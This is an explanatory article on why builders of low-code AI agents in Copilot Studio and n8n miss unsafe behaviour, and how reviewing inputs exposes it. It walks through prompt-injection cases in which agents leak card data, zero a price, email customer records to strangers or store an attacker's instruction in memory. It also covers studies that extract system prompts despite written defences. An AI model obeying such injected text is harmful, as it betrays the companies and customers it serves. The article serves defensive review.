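# Why builders of low-code AI agents miss unsafe behaviour, and how review and testing reveal it

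## How a low-code agent is built and how it chooses its actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which actions to take and carries them out through connected services, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a file store. Low-code tools let people assemble agents from ready-made parts and plain-language instructions, with little or no programming. Examples include Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, an open-source platform that lets users link applications in a visual editor and that organisations can run on their own servers.

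An agent's builder is the person who assembles and publishes it (Microsoft uses the term "maker"). Builders need no technical background. Moore (2026), in *Agents that are persistent*, gives the example of a personnel specialist who knows nothing about workflows or agent architectures and describes in ordinary words how the company takes on new employees. Pluto Security, a security firm that has tested Copilot Studio, estimates that a builder can assemble an agent in an afternoon without writing code.

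The security problem comes from what agents read. An agent that handles incoming mail reads text from strangers, and that text helps determine what the agent does next. In a January 2026 post, Microsoft's Defender researchers warned that an attacker who influences an agent's plan can cause harm using only the permissions the agent already has, which makes the harm hard to detect with traditional controls. How this can happen depends on an agent's parts and how it chooses among them.

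### What the builder configures

Copilot Studio currently comes in two versions. Appleby (2026) presented the rebuilt version in *Meet the new Copilot Studio* in June 2026, and the older one remains available as the "classic experience". Builders cannot move an agent from one to the other. The versions differ a good deal in their screens but much less in their parts.

The builder starts with instructions, which set out the agent's purpose, tone, scope and rules. Microsoft's *Orchestration with Copilot Studio*, a training exercise for builders, explains that the platform adds these instructions to the model's input on every turn. One sample rule in the exercise forbids the agent from ever offering to create a file. Microsoft describes this rule as a hard restriction, which seems too strong, because the model usually follows a written rule but may not always do so. A setting that removes the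 ability to create files would be a stronger restriction.

A trigger is the event that starts the agent. It may be a chat message, an incoming email, a new row in a table or a time of day. Except when a chat message starts it, the agent runs without a user present. Event triggers fire only after the builder has published the agent, according to Classmethod's *[Copilot Studio] Tried Templates, Autonomous Triggers, and Multi-Agent*, a walkthrough that quotes Microsoft's documentation.

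Tools are the actions the agent can call, such as sending an email or updating a record. Each has a name, a description, inputs and outputs. Most tools come from connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services, and each connector supplies one or more tools. Builders can add tools one at a time or several at once. For example, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists a preview feature from November 2025 that gives an agent a whole set of Outlook or SharePoint tools in one step.

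Knowledge sources are the documents, sites and tables that the agent can search for answers but cannot change. Microsoft's *Agents overview* describes how, in the new version, the builder also chooses the model and can connect other agents that this one can delegate work to. A single agent may use several models. When Pluto Security ran its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the planning by default, GPT-4.1 mini answered the prompts that builders placed inside a conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the browser. These defaults change often.

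The remaining sign-in and sharing settings determine who can reach the agent and whose account it uses when it acts. Builders can publish to a website, a mobile app, Facebook or Microsoft Teams. Only some agents require users to sign in; Pluto Security tested a demonstration website that anonymous visitors could use. A tool may act as the signed-in user or with the builder's permissions. In *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, Moore (2026) also announced accounts that belong to the agent itself.

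In n8n the same parts appear as boxes called nodes, which the user joins with lines. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, distinguish four types. Trigger nodes start the workflow and supply its first data, action nodes carry out tasks in outside services, and core nodes provide general functions such as branching and scheduling. The fourth type is a cluster for AI work, in which smaller nodes attached to a main node supply, for instance, the model, a memory or tools.

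### Fixed workflows, orchestrators and mixtures of the two

In a fixed workflow, the builder sets the order of the steps. Copilot Studio's older mode, classic orchestration, works this way. A user's message has to match the trigger phrases of a "topic", a conversation flow that the builder wrote, and a tool runs only where a topic explicitly calls it (Microsoft's *Overview of tools*). Building an agent this way is laborious, and the agent fails when people phrase things unexpectedly, but a reviewer can see every possible sequence of actions on the canvas.

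An orchestrator uses a language model to choose, at run time, which tools and knowledge sources to use and in what order. Microsoft calls this mode generative orchestration. Its architecture guide describes the result as a plan, an ordered list of steps that the platform then executes. The builder supplies the tools and knowledge sources, and the orchestrator writes a new plan for each message or event, so two emails on the same subject can lead to different actions.

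The orchestrator chooses among the available parts mostly by comparing the request with their names and descriptions, and names count for more than descriptions. It also fills in the inputs. In Microsoft's training exercise, a user asks for the accounts in Texas, and the orchestrator picks the tool "Find Account" and enters "TX", because the description of that input specifies a two-letter state code. When the user then asks for all the details on "them", the orchestrator does not repeat the search. It takes the four accounts from the previous answer and calls a second tool once for each, a sequence that no builder laid out.

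Generative orchestration was already the default for new agents in 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Copilot Studio] I tried making my first agent*. The rebuilt version of Copilot Studio has no way to switch it off, according to Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience*, which advises builders who need precise control over every step to stay with the classic version.

The newer runtime also gives the model more freedom after the plan has started. Microsoft calls the software between the builder's design and the model a "harness". It determines when to call the model and what to send it, and it calls the tools. Lubenheimer's *Copilot Studio Has Three Harnesses Now* (2026) reproduces part of Microsoft's comparison, in which the standard harness follows the paths the builder has made, while the newer one retries and finds alternative paths when something goes wrong. (The newer one was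 called the "GitHub Copilot harness" until October, when Microsoft (2026) renamed it the "Microsoft Copilot harness".) This helps in a process with many ambiguous decision points, but a builder who has watched one successful run has seen only one of the many paths the agent could take.

Many real systems fall in between. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n template that checks a Gmail inbox every 15 minutes. A model sorts each message into a category such as high priority, inquiry or billing, then drafts a reply using a prompt written for that category. A reply to a billing message confirms the amount, due date and invoice number. The workflow then labels the message and saves the reply as a draft. The model picks the branch and writes the words, and a badly misled model could get both wrong, but it could not send the draft because the workflow ends before that step.

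Copilot Studio permits similar mixtures, and two of its parts are easy to confuse. A prompt node makes a single call to a model inside a fixed workflow, for example to translate a text or extract the figures from an invoice, and passes the result to the next step. An agent node calls a complete agent, which may plan and use its own tools before the workflow continues. Each appears as one box on the canvas, so a reviewer has to open every box that contains a model and check whether it has tools.

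An orchestrator can also call a fixed flow as one of its tools. Microsoft's architecture guide recommends this design for payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, and suggests approval steps for medium-risk work.

Tang and colleagues gathered 6,003 public n8n templates that include a language model and had another model label the main task of each. Planning or agentic execution was the main task in 999 of them, about 17 per cent, behind text generation (31 per cent) and information extraction (18 per cent). The labels look sound, since they agreed with a manual check in 192 of 200 cases. But templates are examples that people share, so they are weak evidence of what companies run.

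### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers, and uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. It produces text by repeating this computation. When the text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding software carries out the call.

When an email starts an agent, the platform fills the sequence with the builder's instructions, the names and descriptions of the tools, and the contents of the email. After the first step, it adds whatever the first tool returned. Microsoft confirms in its FAQ on generative orchestration that the agent uses both the data from the event and the builder's instructions to decide which part to call and how to respond.

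The platform can mark where each piece of the input begins, and developers train models to give the builder's instructions precedence over text from other sources, such as emails. This helps a great deal, but the model processes the markers together with the text they mark. After training, the model will probably treat an email as material to work on, but it could still follow a sentence in the email as an instruction. Database programmers had a comparable problem and solved it by sending the command separately from the values, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. An ordinary language model can't use this solution because it has no separate channel for instructions.

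The builder also can't prevent the email from affecting what the agent does, since an agent that ignored its mail would be useless. The agent has to enter the amount from the email in the record, and if the sender asks about refunds, it should look up the refund rules. Honest emails are full of requests, and the model has to distinguish requests the builder would let a stranger make from those the builder would not. It has only a few sentences of instructions to guide it, written by someone who was probably thinking of honest senders.

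Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the agent and types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the agent reads, such as a document, web page or email, and the person using the agent may never see it. An agent that starts on incoming mail has no user in the usual sense, because the sender triggers it but is not the person it works for. An injection by email therefore counts as indirect.

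Microsoft lists classifiers in Copilot Studio that inspect user messages, trigger data, tool outputs and knowledge content, and stop the run when they detect an attack. Pluto Security found that one layer of defence reliably caught text that openly looked like an instruction, but cautioned that no detection layer is fully reliable. The classifiers estimate whether a text is hostile, and any text that passes still enters the same sequence as the builder's instructions.

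### The invoice agent on an ordinary day

The post by Microsoft's Defender researchers describes a finance agent at Contoso, a fictional company that Microsoft uses in its examples. Every email to Contoso's invoice mailbox starts the agent. It has two tools: one uses the payment details in the email to create or update a record in the customer-management system, and the other sends a confirmation to the sender. The builder has also uploaded a finance-policy file so that the agent can answer questions about payment terms, refunds and invoice handling. The instructions limit the agent to invoice data and basic finance questions. An orchestrator chooses how to combine these parts.

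The researchers do not narrate an uneventful run, so the following one is an illustration derived from their set-up. A supplier sends invoice 2071 for 1,840 euros, due on 30 November, and closes with a question: does Contoso pay on the due date or in a monthly batch? The email starts the agent. The orchestrator receives the sender's address, the subject and the body, together with the builder's instructions and the descriptions of the two tools and the policy file. It might then produce this plan:

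| Step | Part used | What the orchestrator fills in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance-policy file | A search phrase about payment dates, taken from the supplier's question |
| 2 | Customer-records tool | Supplier, invoice number, amount and due date, taken from the email |
| 3 | Email tool | The sender's address, and a reply that confirms the invoice and answers the question with the result of step 1 |

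The supplier gets a quick, correct answer, and nobody at Contoso has had to do anything. Most builders would rightly count this as a success.

The orchestrator added the first step only because of the supplier's last sentence. If the email had contained only the invoice, the orchestrator would have had no reason to search the policy file, and a two-step plan would have been enough. A stranger's wording thus added a search to the plan and shaped an outgoing email, just as the builder intended when uploading the file. The attack that Microsoft's researchers go on to describe also relies on the orchestrator's freedom to change its plan in response to incoming text.

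A fixed workflow could also have handled the invoice. A model step would extract the four details, the next step would write them to the record, and the last would send a standard confirmation to the address the email came from. But the workflow would not have answered the supplier's question unless the builder had foreseen such questions and added a branch for them.

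## Why the builder does not see the unsafe behaviour

The builder of Contoso's invoice agent would see that invoice 2071 was recorded correctly and the supplier's question was answered, and would have no reason to look further. As a result, the builder may not foresee before publication that the agent could also do something harmful, or may not notice when it does so afterwards. These failures need different remedies, because a builder who foresees the harm can change the agent before publishing it, while noticing an attack depends on who examines the agent's runs and what they look for.

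Microsoft's *Enable Defender real-time agent protection during runtime*, a set-up guide for a security product, warns that the creators of low-code agents often lack the security expertise to anticipate attacks, and that the security team cannot see what the agents do while they run. Both claims are plausible, but the guide offers no data to support them, and Microsoft sells the product it recommends as the solution.

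Nobody seems to have published interviews or surveys asking low-code builders which attacks they considered. Claims about what builders know are therefore based on inference from the agents they configure and on statements by vendors and researchers, some of whom sell agent security.

Lack of training is probably only part of the explanation. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) describes "citizen developers", employees who build software without being programmers, as experienced in their own field but perhaps with only basic training in programming. But trained programmers overlook security too. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), only 9 of 182 developers mentioned security when researchers asked an open question about what they focus on in code review. After the researchers brought up vulnerabilities, 111 said that they always consider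 security. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but the gap suggests that people who know about security often don't think of it until something prompts them. In interviews, two developers said they gave it less attention because their code was internal. The invoice agent also looks internal, since an employee built it and it works on the company's own records, but it receives mail from strangers.

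### The design screen shows parts, not plans

The invoice agent gives the orchestrator three parts, and the builder can read the description of each and reasonably conclude that it is harmless. But the screen does not show the plans that the orchestrator can make from these parts. If a plan has at most three steps and may use the same part more than once, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 possible sequences. With a fourth part there are 84. The inputs vary too, so the same sequence can send different information to different people.

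Most of these sequences are pointless, and the orchestrator would rarely choose them for an ordinary email. But the builder probably thought of only two or three, and nothing on the screen draws attention to the rest.

Testing could reveal some unsafe behaviour, but a builder will naturally test an agent with the work it is meant to do. For the invoice agent, the builder might send a normal invoice, then one without a due date, and check the record each time. Such tests find real faults, but every test invoice comes from someone who wants the agent to succeed. To write a hostile test, the builder would already have to suspect the behaviour the test is supposed to reveal.

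### Tenable's travel agent

An action can also do more than its name suggests. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025), published by the security firm Tenable, describes an experiment with a travel agent that the firm's researchers built in Copilot Studio. The agent handled bookings without human intervention. Its data came from a file of invented customer names and card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared documents and lists.

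The agent had three SharePoint actions. "Create item" logged a new reservation, "get item" fetched a reservation so that the agent could send the customer a summary, and "update item" changed details such as the travel dates or the number of guests. A knowledge source listed prices for extras such as a spa day or a private tour. The researchers also wrote restrictive instructions, which, according to SecurityBrief UK, told the agent to check who a customer was before it disclosed anything or altered a reservation. KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, a reprint of Tenable's press release, describes the same rule.

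The researchers then approached the agent as customers. At first it would not reveal which actions it could perform, but when they reworded the request, it gave a full list with descriptions. According to Tenable, a straightforward request for reservations 23 to 25 was enough to get the credit card information for all three. Finally, the researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

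The card data leaked partly because of a misunderstanding about the "get item" action. The researchers had chosen it over "get items" so that a customer could view only one reservation at a time. It returns one record per call, but nothing limited the number of calls, and the agent made one for each reservation number. The orchestrator also made repeated calls for the four Texas accounts in Microsoft's training exercise, where this was convenient. The main problem was that the action fetched whichever reservation the agent requested without checking whose it was, so a single call could expose a stranger's card.

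The researchers wanted "update item" to let customers change their reservation dates, but it also let the agent change the price. SecurityBrief UK noted that non-technical staff may not realise which fields an agent can change. The identity check would not have prevented this even if the agent had applied it every time, since a verified customer can still ask for a free trip.

A cooperative test would have revealed neither fault, because a tester who looks up one reservation and moves its date by a week gets the expected result.

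Tenable tested one agent, which it built for the experiment, and does not report how many attempts it made. The experiment therefore does not show how many real agents are equally exposed. Tenable also has a commercial interest, and its post ends by promoting a product for securing AI systems. The explanation of the two faults depends little on these limitations, because anyone can check what the two actions permit. In Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, Tenable's Keren Katz concluded more broadly that people can create such risks without knowing it. This seems right about the two actions, whose names gave a false impression even to someone who had thought about limiting access.

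### Written instructions and enforced rules

The identity check was a sentence in the agent's instructions. Such a sentence can look much like a setting to a builder, but the agent can follow a customer's request instead.

Several research groups have measured how often written rules fail, using the rule that an application must not reveal its own instructions. This rule is convenient to test because many builders write it, and researchers can try to break it from outside the application without moving anyone's money.

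Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 custom GPTs between July and October 2024 for *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular task by writing instructions and, optionally, uploading files or connecting outside services. Simple requests for the instructions worked on 9,515 of the GPTs, and disguised requests worked on another 378 where simple ones had failed, so over 98.8 per cent leaked their instructions. The other 107 did not reveal the text, but the researchers used longer conversations to reconstruct instructions for 54 of them that produced similar behaviour.

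Of the applications, 2,157 had a written defence. Simple requests defeated 77.5 per cent of these defences, and disguised requests defeated another 17.6 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent revealed nothing.

The defences had some effect, since the study's figures imply that practically every application without a written defence gave in to a simple request. This comparison somewhat overstates their effect, because the study seems to count every application that resisted to the end as defended, including those whose instructions nobody could read. Defences that merely forbade disclosure were the weakest. Longer ones, with examples of hostile requests and a prescribed refusal, held up better, but some still failed against requests that the instructions explicitly listed as forbidden. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model does not always choose the most probable next token. If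 so, a rule that holds when the builder tests it can still fail later.

The second large study supports the same conclusion, but its figures are inconsistent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14,904 custom GPTs and gives the share that leaked their instructions as 92.20 per cent in the abstract and 92.90 per cent in the text. The counts for the separate categories add up to only about 4,650 applications, of which 4,318 leaked. This matches the higher percentage, so the result probably rests on just under a third of the 14,904, which is still a large sample. The applications' age is a more serious limitation, since people created them between November 2023 and January 2024, and models have changed a great deal since then.

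Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report more recent evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and agent-building services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent every request ten times. Where a developer could not confirm a leak, they counted it only if consistent text appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed. In all, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0 to 93.5 per cent. Newer models and different platforms had evidently not solved the problem.

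About 52 per cent of the leaking applications contained a written defence, so hundreds of builders foresaw this threat and relied on a sentence to stop it. The figure is not a failure rate, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many applications had a defence that held. Other builders apparently assumed that nobody would read their instructions. In 1.6 per cent of the leaks, the text included access secrets such as API keys, the codes that identify an application to an outside service and let it use that service. For example, the developer of a popular travel-planning application had put the key for a map service in its instructions.

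Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside models and found that as a model begins its reply, its attention (the weight it gives to different parts of its input) shifts from the defensive sentence towards the attacker's request. This is consistent with the failures, but the analysis does not establish the cause of each of the 1,064 leaks.

There is some evidence that written defences work. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, rebuilt a number of custom GPTs with added defensive wording, repeated the same attacks and concluded that the wording was an effective protection. But an attacker who meets a refusal can try a different attack. Defensive wording is easy to add and worth including, but it isn't enough to enforce a rule that must never fail.

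Leaking instructions is also a different harm from taking an unsafe action. An agent leaks its instructions by producing text, but to change a price it has to call a tool with particular inputs, and a permission or approval step can still block that call. A leak rate of 90 per cent therefore does not mean that 90 per cent of agents would change a price on request. The leaks are still relevant because they show that written rules can fail, and the travel agent's identity check was a rule of the same kind.

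### Incoming content as data

Builders also have little reason to expect that an agent might follow instructions in an email. In most office software, reading a document does not change what the program does next. Someone who has spent years copying invoices into a spreadsheet will think of an invoice as a supplier, a number, an amount and a date. To them, the worst a bad invoice can do is put a wrong value in the record.

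But the model processes the whole email together with its instructions. Wu and colleagues point out that in custom GPTs, text from web pages and uploaded files can likewise override the builder's instructions without changing their wording. They therefore tested whether attackers could cause tool misuse through web pages and knowledge files, as well as through the chat.

Limiting an agent's scope in its instructions is a common precaution, but it is less useful than it seems. The builder of the invoice agent limited it to invoice data and basic finance questions. This limit is a written instruction, so the email it is meant to guard against can weaken it, though the builder probably pictured it as a filter that would stop anything else. A builder who reread the instructions after such an attack would find them unchanged.

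### What n8n builders prepare for

We can also infer what builders have in mind from the precautions they took in published workflows. Tang and colleagues searched their 6,003 public n8n templates for platform-level error handling, meaning settings or steps that determine what happens when something in the workflow fails. They found it in 1,829 templates, about 30 per cent.

The researchers then traced each error-handling point backwards to see whether a model's output led to it. They discarded the path if it reached an outside tool first, since the builder probably had a failure in that tool in mind. This left 684 templates, about 11 per cent of the total, with error handling that they could connect to a model. Most of the settings were simple, such as trying again, continuing despite the error or passing on a result even when data are missing. Steps that deliberately stop the workflow with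 an error were much rarer.

Error handling responds when a service is unavailable or a model returns text in the wrong format, but it is not a security control. If an attacker causes a model to write a well-formed message to the wrong person, no error occurs, and a setting that continues despite errors would not stop the message anyway. According to the figures, many builders did not prepare even for ordinary model failures, so they are less likely to have prepared for failures caused by an attacker.

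One template that Tang and colleagues examined closely has more checks than most. Someone uploads an invoice through Slack, a workplace chat service, and a Claude model extracts its details. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. In ambiguous cases, a person decides whether to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. These checks are sensible, but the researchers point out that they mainly catch malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous output, and do not fully check the details against the original invoice. They also do not establish that the invoice is genuine, so a forged one with a plausible amount could pass.

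Approval by a person would be a more direct precaution. To see how often builders require it, the researchers followed the connections forwards from each model for up to six steps and recorded whether they reached an action in an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database:

| Where the model's output leads | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To an outside action, through checks, branches or other workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
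| Directly to an outside action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| To an outside action, with human approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| To no outside action that the researchers could find | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Unclear, because they could not trace a model step | 372 | 6.20% |

In 68.32 per cent of the templates, then, a model's output can lead to an outside action and no path includes a human approval step. The 2.78 per cent counted as having human approval could include templates where only one of several paths requires it. The method could also miss some human review because it recognises only explicit approval steps. The Gmail template, for example, saves a reply as a draft for someone to read and send.

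Public templates also differ from the workflows that companies run. Many are demonstrations, and their creators may expect users to add an approval step before using them with real customers. Some may have known the risk and accepted it for a low-stakes task. The survey is good evidence that approval steps are rare in the examples new builders learn from, but weaker evidence that the creators were unaware of the danger.

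### Why a hijacked run looks like a successful one

Suppose that the builder has published the agent and an attacker's text gets through and determines what it does. This is a hijacked run. It uses the tools that the builder supplied, with the permissions that the builder granted, so every step can finish normally. There is no failed login and no error message. The travel agent illustrates the difficulty. Tenable did not publish a run history, but a list of the actions alone would look much the same for an honest customer and for the researchers:

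| Action in the list | An honest customer's run | The researchers' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Get item | Fetches the customer's own reservation | Fetches other customers' reservations with their card details |
| Update item | Changes the travel dates | Changes the price to $0 |

The researchers' request for three reservations would add two more calls to "get item", but a family that had booked three trips could produce the same list of calls. To tell the runs apart, someone would have to open the individual steps, compare the inputs with the request and know which reservations belonged to the person asking. Few builders are likely to do this for runs that finished without an error. The usual measures of success, such as completed bookings and average response time, help even less, because the free trip counts as one more booking with a quick response.

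In a chat, the user might notice a strange reply, but this helps only if the user is honest. In Tenable's experiment, the user was the attacker and had no reason to report it. When an email starts the agent, it may run without anyone inside the company watching. The invoice agent sends its confirmation to the person who wrote the email, so the attacker may be the only person who reads it. Contoso might learn of the problem weeks later, when an employee finds a wrong record or a customer complains, and by then it may be hard to trace the damage to one email among thousands.

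Automatic alerts can shorten this delay, but they may not reach the builder. Microsoft's Defender protection, for example, can block a suspicious tool call, notify the user and raise an alert in the Defender portal. But an agent triggered by incoming mail has no user to notify, and the portal is a tool for security staff. Security administrators and the administrators of Microsoft's low-code platform must also work together to switch the protection on.

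Microsoft says that without it, low-code agents run with no security inspection. That seems overstated for Copilot Studio, since Microsoft's documentation lists built-in classifiers that can stop a run. But a company that relies on those classifiers alone will get no alert about an attack they fail to recognise. Even when an alert does reach the security team, the analyst may know only that a tool call looked suspicious. The builder knows whether the agent was supposed to make that call, but may never have seen the alert.

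## Listing every input that an outsider can write to

Because a hijacked run is hard to spot afterwards, a review should begin before the agent is published. An attacker can inject a prompt only by getting text to the model, so the reviewer should first list the agent's inputs and mark the untrusted ones. An untrusted input is any content reaching the model that someone outside the builder's control can write or change, which can include a colleague's document.

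### How to draw up the list

The reviewer goes through the agent's configuration and writes down every trigger, every knowledge source and every tool that returns a result. Each entry then needs an answer to three questions:

1. Who can write to it?
2. Does the text reach the model?
3. Does a person see the text before the model does?

People who don't own a source can often write to it. A sales department may own the customer records, but a website visitor who fills in a contact form also writes to them. In a shared folder, everyone with editing rights is a writer. Microsoft's Defender researchers describe an agent that summarises documents in SharePoint. A malicious employee edits a document that they are allowed to edit. When the agent reads it, it opens a confidential file that the employee could not have opened and tries to email the contents to an outside address. A runtime check, which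 inspects a planned action just before the agent carries it out, blocks the email. A reviewer who had asked only whether strangers could reach the folder would have missed the danger.

Listing individual fields where possible helps, because an attacker may need only one. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections written partly by Microsoft security staff, describes an attack through a single spreadsheet cell. A user asked a command-line program about one customer, and the text in the cell caused the model to include information from other rows in its answer. The terminal then sent that information out in a network request.

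Text typed into some fields never reaches the model. A workflow may discard it, or ordinary code may convert it to a number or a date, which can't carry an instruction. To identify these fields, the reviewer can type a harmless but unusual word into each one and look for it in the model's input, if the platform displays that input.

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, automated this check. Their program puts markers into the fields that an outsider controls, runs the workflow and traces which markers reach the request to the model, and whether anything shortens or filters the text on the way. They applied it to n8n and to GitHub Actions, a service that automates work on software projects. They assumed attackers who could not edit, approve or manually run a workflow, but could submit forms, send emails and chat messages, or change records in a connected service. With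 this access alone, the researchers hijacked 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates. These counts don't give the share of low-code agents that an outsider could hijack, and nearly all the hijacked workflows were on GitHub, a platform for programmers.

In one of the GitHub cases, the workflow placed the outsider's text in a separate section with a warning that it was untrusted, and the agent could run only a few permitted commands. The researchers still got the agent to disclose credentials. Google, which supplied the component, has fixed the flaw. A warning label may make an attack harder, but the reviewer should still keep the input on the list and mark it as untrusted.

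### Zenity's replica of a customer-service agent

An email inbox is the easiest input to identify, and a 2025 experiment shows how much an open one can expose. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Customers sent requests to an inbox, and the agent looked up previous work for the customer, chose a suitable consultant and forwarded the request with the background. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the security firm Zenity built a simplified replica of this agent and attacked it.

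Every email to the inbox triggered the replica. Its knowledge source was a file of about ten rows that matched each customer account to a support representative. It had one tool that fetched customer records from Salesforce and another that sent emails. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for it and confirmed that it behaved as intended before they attacked it.

The researchers then wrote to the inbox as a stranger would. The agent answered the first email with the name of the file it used as its knowledge source. It answered a similar email with a list of its tools, including a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally. Knowing these names made the next attacks easier. The researchers got the agent to send them the whole file, and they estimate that a single run could send out about 100 rows of a longer one. They also got it to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send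 those. Nobody at the receiving end had to click on or approve anything.

Zenity Labs presents the last result as the theft of a company's entire customer database, but its evidence is one email containing dozens of records, as many as would fit. Further emails might have fetched the rest, but Zenity does not describe any or say how many attempts each attack took. It also writes at times as though it had hijacked McKinsey's own agent, but it tested only a replica, which may have lacked restrictions that the real agent had. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming results.

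Microsoft's response makes the central finding more credible. Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft opened a case a week later. It confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Zenity repeated its tests the next day and found the attacks no longer worked. Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 reward.

The scope of the fix is less certain, because Microsoft gave Zenity no details. Zenity inferred from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added or adjusted Copilot Studio's classifiers for hostile text, and concluded that attackers would find other wordings that pass. This is plausible, since people can phrase the same request in many ways, but Zenity's report does not describe an attack that succeeded after the fix. In another post, Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot Studio's built-in protections may not be enough for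 organisations with advanced security needs, and recommends that they add another layer.

If Zenity is right about the fix, anyone could still write to the agent afterwards, and the agent could still read customer records and send email. Zenity advises builders to specify exactly which addresses may start an agent. This is good advice for an agent that serves a known group of people, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from new customers. Even an approved sender may forward a message that someone else wrote.

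Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an independent commentary, admits to an instinctive suspicion of security firms' reports, because the firms often exaggerate their findings to promote themselves, but takes Zenity's seriously because Microsoft did. It accepts that the fix stops the attack as Zenity described it and expects attackers to find others. The article relies on Zenity's account and reports no new tests, so it is not separate evidence about the fix.

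The commentator also doubts that anyone searching Microsoft's logs would easily find the one entry in which customer data goes to a stranger. Even so, the article calls stopping employees from building agents an overreaction. It suggests limiting the work to a small group, with oversight before publication.

### Inputs that builders overlook

The builder of an email agent will probably list the message body, but the sender also chooses the subject line and display name. Attachments need their own entry because the agent may open them with a different tool, and a PDF can contain text that does not appear on the page.

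Anyone can write to an employee's calendar by sending an invitation with a title and a description, and many calendar systems display it before the employee has accepted. An agent that summarises the day's meetings would read the stranger's description along with the other entries. Calendars are easy to leave off the list because they seem to belong to the employee.

Outsiders can also reach internal records through web forms. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports two cases. In the first, a public form for sales enquiries accepted any text from visitors who had not signed in. Researchers showed that an agent in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, could treat instructions in the form as trusted and send data about sales leads by email. In the second, text in a SharePoint form could cause connected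 actions to send customer data to an attacker's address. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, names Copilot Studio as the affected product. The flaw's severity rating was 7.5 out of 10. Salesforce and Microsoft have since patched the flaws.

Neither form looks like part of an agent. A marketing team may have set up such a form years before anyone connected an agent to the records behind it, and the agent's own screen shows a connector to the customer database but not the form. So for every table or list that the agent reads, the reviewer has to ask the data's owner how new entries get there.

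If the agent searches the web, anyone can write to its input by publishing a page that the search might return. Restricting the search to the company's own site helps, but visitors may still be able to post reviews or comments there.

Tool descriptions are also an input, because the orchestrator uses them to choose its actions. Fendley and colleagues note that more tools may appear during a session, for example when the agent connects to another service. Builders control the descriptions they write themselves, but an outside company that supplies descriptions may be able to change them after the review.

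The same caution applies to "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In a demonstration that Chang and colleagues describe, an attacker altered a legitimate skill about good security practice by adding text that was invisible on screen. When a user who had installed and trusted the skill called on it in Claude, the added text directed Claude to run a command of the attacker's choice. A reviewer should therefore record who can change such a file, even if it came from a reputable collection.

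Finally, one agent may read what another has written. Suppose one agent summarises customer complaints and a second uses the summaries to prepare refunds. The second agent never reads a complaint, but a customer's words can still influence the summary. Chang and colleagues point out that a system's policy determines whether it treats another agent's messages as trusted. A cautious policy would treat a message as untrusted if the agent that wrote it had read anything untrusted.

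### Text that the agent reads later

An attacker can get text to an agent without starting the agent themselves. They can fill in a web form on Monday, and the text may stay in a customer record until Thursday, when an employee asks the agent about that customer. The employee is honest and the request is ordinary, but the agent reads the attacker's text.

The delay can be much longer if the agent has a memory, which stores information from one conversation for use in later ones. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, through an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary was helpful. After the user replied, it saved an instruction from the attacker in its memory. The instruction remained across conversations and affected later answers that contained the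 user's secrets.

Deleting the document would not have deleted the stored instruction. An agent may also treat its memory as trusted guidance, even though the text came from a stranger. Memory therefore needs its own entry in the list. Anyone who can write to a source that the agent reads while it can save information may be able to write to its memory too. The reviewer should also note where the platform keeps the memory, so that someone can inspect and clear it.

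Text can also have a delayed effect even if the agent has no special memory. An instruction in an invoice might do nothing when a user asks for a summary and take effect only when someone asks the agent to pay. A reviewer who saw a correct summary could easily conclude that the invoice was harmless.

The list should therefore include the places where the agent writes text as well as those where it reads it. Contoso's invoice agent copies payment details from emails into customer records. If one of those fields accepts free text, a stranger can write to the record by sending an email, and every other agent that reads the record then has an untrusted input. The builders of those agents may have approved the customer database as an internal source without knowing that the invoice agent exists.

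### When a person sees the content first

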